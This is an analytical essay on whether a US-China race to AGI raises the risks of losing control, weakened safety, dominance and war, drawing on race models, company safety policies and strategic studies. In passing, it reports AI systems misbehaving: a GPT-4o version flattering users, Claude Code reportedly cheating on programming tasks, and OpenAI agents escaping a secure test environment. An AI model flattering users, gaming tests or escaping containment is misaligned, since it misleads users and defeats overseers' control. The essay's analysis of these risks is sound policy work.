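Some argue that a race to build AGI would make loss of control more likely, because building it is faster and easier if nobody takes the trouble to make it safe. A race would leave less time for work on alignment and draw people and money away from it. It would also make cooperation on safety harder for American and Chinese researchers, and secrecy would limit public debate. One uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of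 them dismissed safety concerns.

How much a race adds to this danger depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even a hurried developer will probably manage it, and if it is impossible, a few more years of research won't help. A race adds the most danger if the difficulty is in between, where a careful developer would succeed and a hurried one would fail. Nobody knows whether that is the case. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review from that year in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that such AI threatens human survival or that it doesn't.

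The danger of losing a race to superintelligence is a good reason for America not to start one. But if China were already racing, holding back would make an American defeat more likely. This part of the argument therefore depends on the view that China has not yet joined such a race. If China did join, the case against racing would rest only on the risks of war and loss of control.

Rendall and colleagues want states to share what they learn about alignment, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the RAND model, though, better safety methods also lower the cost of acceleration. In the example above, a fall from 30 to 20 would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A race would then do less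 harm, but the countries could no longer count on avoiding one.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Some safety work doesn't slow development, although all these arguments assume that it does. Companies struggle to sell a model that doesn't follow instructions, so they have reason to fix that fault even in a race. Abraham and colleagues also note that haste may cause minor accidents, turn the public against AI and stall progress. A race mostly threatens precautions that take time and bring no immediate reward, such as stopping for six months to check a system that already seems to work.

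The pressure to race also depends on first place being worth much more than second. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes a supporter of racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If the country in second place can copy the winner or steal its work, racing is worth less. In the RAND example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from acceleration from 24 to 9. Even a loss of 10 would then make mutual restraint possible, although each country would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other would hold back. However, a government that expects the winner to take all may race even if it is wrong.

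The simplest models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide development and can always speed it up by taking resources away from safety. But a government might want to hold back and be unable to make its competing companies do so. It also cannot bind its successors, as Jervis points out, so even a trusted rival may change course under a new leader.

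A government can also reduce competition among its own companies without its rival's help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raised the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent when every team knew the others' capabilities, and all five teams could be in the same country. Common safety rules would stop a country's companies from undercutting each other on safety, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But a merged project would put more power in fewer hands, and rules that slowed every American company would reduce America's lead over China.

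### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks America should get well ahead in AI so that it has time to make the technology safe. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a close race would be extremely dangerous. With a lead of only two months, America would have to rush through the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead by, say, pausing for six months or using much of its computing power for alignment research. Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. America should instead use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as Aschenbrenner thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

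The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this. In the example with enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 1 would allow complete safety. But the model assigns capabilities at random, and teams can't respond to a rival's lead by investing more. In reality, America would have to stay ahead of a country that could see what it was doing and try harder. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world the essay describes more likely.

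Katzke and Futerman doubt that a lead can be both long and safe from attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that China would leave an American project alone only if it didn't know how far the project had got, didn't understand its importance, or expected to win. A project of this size would be hard to hide. If China didn't understand its importance, it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no need to race either. If China expected to win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. This argument may overstate the risk of attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but easier if one side's AI were visibly improving at great speed.

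The current American lead of a few months is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. America's advantage in computing power could widen the lead, but theft could erase it. Aschenbrenner warned that poor security at American laboratories would let China steal the most important methods.

A long lead also helps only if the leader uses it to make its AI safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* the leader always does this, because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin than it needs. But a government might prefer to keep its whole lead for military or economic advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration, while seeking dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Even a government that cared would need to know how large its lead was. If it believed it was two years ahead but feared the lead was only two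 months, it would be reluctant to pause.

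## Has competition weakened safety in practice?

Competition has weakened some of the safety promises that AI companies make, and the companies say so. It is harder to establish whether competition has made their systems less safe. Most of the direct pressure has come from other companies, often in the same country. Rivalry between states has contributed mainly as a political argument against regulation.

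### Shorter tests and weak security

The race models assume that developers cut precautions to keep up. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that this is already happening. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

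Part of the evidence is how long outsiders get to test a model before its release. By 2025, the reports companies published with new models typically described external tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

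Testers may have become faster with practice, and Brundage accepts that this explains some of the change. But if practice explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. These examples don't settle the matter, because models now do more things for more people. People would find more faults even if companies caught the same share as before.

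Brundage also cites evidence about security. RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state-backed hackers, yet they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. Haste does not explain all of this weakness. Anthropic (2026), in an announcement about its safety policy, quotes RAND's judgement that the highest standard of protection is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But competition gives companies a reason to build the models despite this weakness.

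### Promises that depend on rivals

Brundage's best evidence comes from the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. Each framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Brundage notes that all three companies say they may relax their safeguards if others do.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group advises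 on safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It had made this promise in 2023 and repeated it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

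In its longer explanation, Anthropic puts less weight on competition. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. A company with no rivals would have had the same problem. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards in its old policy.

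The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains some firm commitments. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its closest competitors can make such a case, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause if it is in a close race against careless rivals. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the greatest risks in that situation.

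Anthropic fears a world in which careful developers pause and reckless ones set the pace, but it says this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up its promise because of competition it expected, before a less careful rival had forced it to choose. Its argument applies to developers in any country. Its closest competitors are American, so the pressure was mainly commercial, though rivalry with China probably contributed to the political climate it complained of.

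Companies can also push each other towards caution. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Governments then began to require such documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a new framework to explain how it meets rules in California and the European Union.

### China as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Companies have used this idea to ask for specific favours. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could harm the economy and national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but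 it did not become law. Supporters had warned that America would lose the race to China without the ban.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, if rules slow development enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty release takes away. He doubts that any lead would last. In one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Supporters of racing can instead treat these figures as a reason to move faster, because even a short delay could erase a small lead.

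How much a rule harms competitiveness depends on what it requires. Abiri cites research suggesting that the effects of regulation are generally small, but much of that research is about environmental rules. A duty to report accidents would hardly slow an AI company, whereas a compulsory six-month test could use up most or all of America's current lead.

In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order against state AI laws. The order describes America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and calls for companies to be free of cumbersome regulation. Trump had also warned that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted by ASIS International).

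The order cannot cancel state laws by itself. It directs the attorney general to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that have them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. Officials must also draft a national law to replace the state laws.

China was only one of the reasons for the order. Trump also objected that fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. None of these objections depends on competition with China. American AI companies had also lobbied hard for such a measure. In the same month, as the Center for AI Safety reported, the administration cleared the H200 sales to China, which would be odd if it mainly feared that China would catch up. The race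 with China made the order easier to defend, but it was probably not the main cause.

The effect of the order on safety is also unclear. Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, but few made significant progress on safety. Illinois has since passed a law on outside audits of AI companies. A federal standard could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years but require leading developers to hire licensed auditors. Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill so far but expected it to fail.

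Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. When Beijing issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped the earlier draft's general licensing requirement and its clause on the truth and accuracy of model outputs. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so Abiri infers their motives from speeches and successive drafts. Competition is a plausible motive, but officials may also have dropped the truth clause because no company could comply with it.

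Beijing also kept many requirements, including that companies register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Complying slowed Chinese developers and cost them money during a supposed race. This shows that a government will accept some delay to protect what it cares about most, in this case largely political control. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a similar delay to prevent a loss of control over AI.

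### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to back down because he was concerned that the military could use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The dispute was about who sets the limits on a weapon or a spying tool, not how well the model behaves.

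Two courts have explained the government's conduct differently. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, sided with the Pentagon two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. A government could punish a critic or distrust a supplier without having a foreign rival, although Hegseth's belief that "speed wins" in military AI may have made him less willing to accept limits.

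Commercial competition weakened Anthropic's position. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the California ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. A company's limits on military use will therefore hold only while no capable competitor offers to work without them. Anthropic did have some bargaining power, though, because its technology was hard to replace. In June, Transformer relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and took this as a sign that the dispute was easing.

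### The call to slow down

In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. By June 2026 his company, Anthropic, wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, because AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

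Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them under antitrust law. Their lawyers argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to advance more slowly than they would under competition. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs treat the companies' public statements as the illegal agreement. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies decide how safe it is through private deals.

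Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

The warm response suggests that these companies are in something like a trust dilemma. But it is easy to agree in public, and a company can sincerely want its rivals to slow down while it hurries on. The episode also shows that some obstacles to cooperation are domestic, since the US government could grant a waiver without consulting China.

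### Restraint under pressure

Competition did not stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos Preview from the public. By June the company had extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but it still had not released the model publicly. This is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product, but weaker evidence about a close race, because Anthropic was ahead at the time and waiting carried less risk. Anthropic also restricted only customers' access, not its own. One policy specialist quoted by Transformer pointed out that the company had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

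Halting training sets a company back more than delaying a release, because it holds up the next model as well as the sale of the current one. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. How far this set OpenAI back depends on how long the pause lasted, since rivals gain little from a few days.

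The US government has also moved towards more oversight. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, which gives officials early access to models with strong cyber abilities. He had withdrawn the order at the last minute a week earlier. Transformer reported that his chief of staff, his treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it, although David Sacks opposed it. OpenAI agreed to take part, and separately proposed compulsory tests, provided that the testers could not block a release.

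Rivalry between states may have encouraged this review. A government that worries about foreign hackers has reason to find out early what a new model can do, and perhaps to use the model itself. Rivalry can therefore give a government reason to oppose general regulation but support tests for military dangers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough these tests are, because the administration classified the details.

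### What can the record show about cause?

Nobody can observe how careful these companies would have been without rivals. The nearest substitute is to compare their behavior over time, but between 2023 and 2026 the models, the tests and the laws all changed along with the competition. Events that coincide are also easy to misread. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that the Pentagon turned against it, but this doesn't appear to have been a concession. Anthropic didn't mention the dispute when it explained the change, and the change did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and drones.

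Stated reasons are useful evidence of whether competition has weakened safety, but they can be self-serving. A company looks better blaming a broken promise on reckless competitors than on the cost of keeping it. Politicians similarly benefit from citing competition with China, because few voters want China to win. Written promises are also only a rough guide to safety, since a company could weaken its policy and still test carefully, or keep a strict policy and apply it badly.

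The evidence that commercial competition has weakened safety is stronger than the evidence that foreign rivalry has, because companies have written into their policies that their precautions depend on what competitors do. The evidence for foreign rivalry is mostly that officials and lobbyists cite it, often alongside other motives that would have been enough on their own to explain their positions. If this is right, common domestic rules could relieve much of the pressure, and fear of China matters mainly as an argument against adopting them.

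Better evidence may come from the companies. OpenAI has promised to announce any change it makes to its safeguards because of a competitor. If the announcement also named the competitor, it would show directly whether the pressure came from another American company or from China.

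## Would a lead in AI let one state dominate the others?

A race to AGI is worth its risks only if coming first brings a very large gain. The largest gain anyone has proposed is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The argument that AI could produce such an advantage has four steps. First, AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Second, the country that reaches this point first pulls away from its rivals. Third, its lead in AI turns into military power. Fourth, that power overcomes even a rival's nuclear weapons. The conclusion depends on all four steps, so if each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have a chance of about 24 per cent.

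### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, Anthropic, which gave outside evaluators from METR unusual access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI probably caused most of the increase, and the evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings.

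A doubled pace is still far from an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this process as a loop in which better models do more research work, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the loop could stall because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding research workers does not add chips. Anthropic's experience counts against the strictest version of this view, in which extra labour hardly helps without extra computing power. But a shortage of chips could slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson thinks whether an explosion happens "could go either way", and expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without one.

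Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up dramatically, perhaps more than tenfold, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### Would the leader pull away?

Faster research widens a lead only under certain conditions, because the rival's research may speed up too. METR's "time horizon" helps show this. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A rival that is *L* months behind therefore has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/3.6, which is about 1.8 for a lag of three months and 3.5 for a lag of six and a half months.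 Recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to six and a half months behind. If the leader's model could manage 27-hour tasks, the rival's would manage tasks of about 15 hours with the shorter lag and 8 hours with the longer one.

If both sides keep doubling every 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead stays ahead by a factor of 1.8. If both speed up to a doubling every 1.8 months and the lag stays at three months, that factor rises to 3.2. The gap becomes very large only if the leader speeds up alone. If the leader doubles every 1.8 months and the rival every 3.6, the factor would grow from 1.8 to 18 within a year. The rival would then need 15 months to catch up to where the leader already was.

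America's advantage in chips is the best reason to expect that a lead in AI would let one state dominate the others. Once AI does the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and American firms control about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms. An analyst quoted by Mowshowitz points out that the American companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so their lead may also be larger than it looks. But a Chinese company that matches today's American models a few months from now could use its own models to speed up its research in the same way. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks the competition is too close for either country to pull far ahead. Drexel also wrote that even many optimistic researchers were losing faith in a sudden take-off, but that was in June, before METR's findings about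 Anthropic.

None of these factors measures power. A country whose AI can handle tasks 1.8 times as long isn't 1.8 times as strong, or even 1.8 times as good at AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect American and Chinese models alike, so the ratio between their horizons should stay mostly the same.

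The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Most are software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse at other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models should be able to handle, as estimated from METR's tasks, with the length they handled in real work at two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google. War resembles this messier work, and an enemy is also trying to make the plan fail.

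### How would AI become military power?

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: irresistible military and cyber attack, a defence against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Most of these require factories, trained people and new ways of working as well as a capable model.

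The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that using AI widely matters more than inventing it first. Ding's RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI, where diffusion means the spread of AI through a country's own economy, not to other countries. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that a state's long-run influence depends on economic growth, and that a general-purpose technology produces growth only after ordinary businesses learn to use it. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. Even there, productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo, because the gains depended on other inventions such as the steam turbine. Ding would therefore judge a country more by whether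 its best laboratories' work reaches small firms in places like Iowa or Qinghai than by the laboratories themselves.

China won't necessarily win. Ding's earlier essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argues that China is weak at spreading new technology through its economy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Microsoft's estimate that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in November 2025, compared with 15.4 per cent in China. China still had 2.6 times as many users because its working-age population is much larger. In Ding's view, these differences matter more than a few months' lead in the best models.

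Armed forces also adopt such technologies slowly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed warfare. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Russia's navy made excellent electric mines, and its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country's electrical industry was weak. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. General backwardness doesn't fully explain Russia's poor use of electricity, because Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills.

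The history also supports part of the case for a decisive lead. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries behind in a general-purpose technology do not automatically catch up, so a strong AI industry could give one side a lasting military edge. The edge would build up through many improvements in logistics, intelligence and production, probably over decades.

AI might shorten those decades. CSIS reports Microsoft's claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, and an AI that could do an engineer's job could help redesign the factories too. It would help less with people who resist change, because the captains who disliked radio already understood what it could do. Ding and Dafoe also warn against relying too heavily on a single case, since some AI systems act autonomously, unlike electricity.

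### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if the leader in AI built far better armed forces, it still couldn't conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. A state with such weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Economic growth from AI, however fast, would not change that. Threats wouldn't help the leader much either, because in a crisis between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome can raise the risk of nuclear war even if its conventional forces are losing.

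To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. As an invented example, suppose the rival has 200 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Better AI might well bring that improvement, but Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't find out whether it had. No realistic test is possible, and a simulation would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. The rival could also add cheap decoys, which would make the search much harder.

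A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable its weapons without the attacker having to find them. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. Even a successful attack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with force.

Missile defence has similar problems. Attackers can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. A state that feared a rival's perfect missile defence could hide small nuclear devices in that country in advance. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, is apparently in part a response to American missile defence. If AI made submarines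 easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

Unlike Fearon, several writers cited by Rendall and colleagues, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, think AI might find submarines and mobile launchers or make a missile shield leak-proof. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's list of obstacles may not account for methods a superintelligence would think of.

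Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no way to reason about policy. Racing to get such an AI first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. This is a fair answer to those who want to race, but it doesn't show that such power is impossible. Fearon concedes that he has no remedy for an AI that could control the minds of officers or leaders, though he considers such an AI fanciful.

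The argument about testing holds up better, because it depends less on what AI can do. A leader would have to risk its own cities on a plan that had never been tried, and nobody could verify a superintelligence's prediction that the plan would work. The argument about countermeasures is weaker, since it assumes that the rival has time to build them. Fearon accepts that delays could matter in conventional war, where a sudden advantage in targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also limits his conclusion to states with nuclear weapons, of which there are only nine.

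### Could spies erase the lead?

Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, steal the results, and rely on using them better. Drexel notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Soviet spies helped end it.

The possibility of theft is the strongest argument against the idea that the leader would pull away. A thief who copied the weights of the best model would immediately erase the lag in models, and security at the leading companies is too weak to rule this out. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a seventh of the computing power it could run far fewer copies. The stolen model would also fall behind. At the current doubling time, a six-month-old copy would have a horizon about a third as long as that of the leader's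 newest model, unless the thief improved it or stole another. And if Ding is right, a country gains little power from a model, whether invented or stolen, until it has learned to use it.

### How large a lead, and for how long?

A lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn it into usable power. A lead also matters more when progress is faster. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

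A lead of a few months could therefore give one state a decisive advantage only if there is an intelligence explosion that its rival cannot join through theft. The leader must also build and deploy its new weapons within those months, which is hard for submarine-tracking sensors and missile interceptors because both need factories. Attacks made entirely of software, such as sabotage of command systems or mass manipulation, would take much less time, so the case for dominance from a short lead rests mostly on them.

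On Ding's account, a lead of a few months hardly matters. The US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio, which suggests that a decisive lead would have to last a decade or more and be a lead in adoption across industry and the armed forces. Fearon thinks that no economic or conventional military lead is large enough to dominate a rival with well-hidden nuclear weapons, provided that the rival can repair its deterrent faster than the leader can undermine it. A much smaller lead would be enough against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

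At the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate. That could matter a good deal in cyber operations or a fight over Taiwan, but it is far too little to disarm China.

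## Could rivalry over AI lead to war?

Rivalry over AI could lead to war in two main ways. A state might attack its rival's AI programme because it feared falling behind or wanted to keep its lead. Or a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, might turn into a war because both sides relied on AI to watch each other, advise their leaders and control their weapons.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that fear leads to war only if leaders also decide that fighting will serve them better than not fighting. States have often feared and hated each other, but wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. Anyone who predicts a war over AI therefore has to explain why deterrence would fail in this case when it has worked against so many other motives for war.

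### When would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A preventive attack, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attacker trying to hold back a country's AI could target its data centres, chip factories and power stations, the models, or the people who build and finance them. Mueller lists missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination and threats among the possible methods.

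In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a wider war with the United States. Some Americans have considered striking first. Stokes, who analyses American strategy, has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved.

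*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when leaders would find such an attack worthwhile. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, Burdette and Demelash think four things matter most: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

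Suppose a government sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will use AGI to destroy its independence, and thinks an attack would cut this to 30 per cent. If the attack also carried a 15 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would be just as bad, the attack would not be worth it. Now suppose the government thinks the danger is 90 per cent and that an attack would cut it to 30 per cent. The same 15 per cent risk may then look acceptable, even though only the government's beliefs have changed.

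Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war is unlikely. It is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to build it to keep its lead. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this with enough confidence to risk war with a nuclear power.

The two researchers also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they repeat this conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The country that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to act on a guess about what AGI can do, against an opponent that might already be using it. A country that had AGI would know what it was worth and might have better means of attack. If this is right, the danger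 wouldn't end when one country won the race, and Beijing would have reason to worry about an American victory even if it had no plans to attack.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of attack to prevent a race. They call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under this scheme, a state wouldn't try to dominate the others through superintelligence because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

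The sabotage would come in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw something alarming, its hackers or agents could covertly spoil a training run. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy and no great power would wait for a rival to gain such an advantage. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and distinguish ordinary uses of AI from projects that threaten other states.

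This is both a prediction and a recommendation, and the prediction could be true even if the recommendation were bad advice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates the two. The prediction is that China would act to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would back down to avoid a world war and so would not build superintelligence alone. The recommendation is to try to bring about a world where both countries advance slowly and safely under the threat of sabotage.

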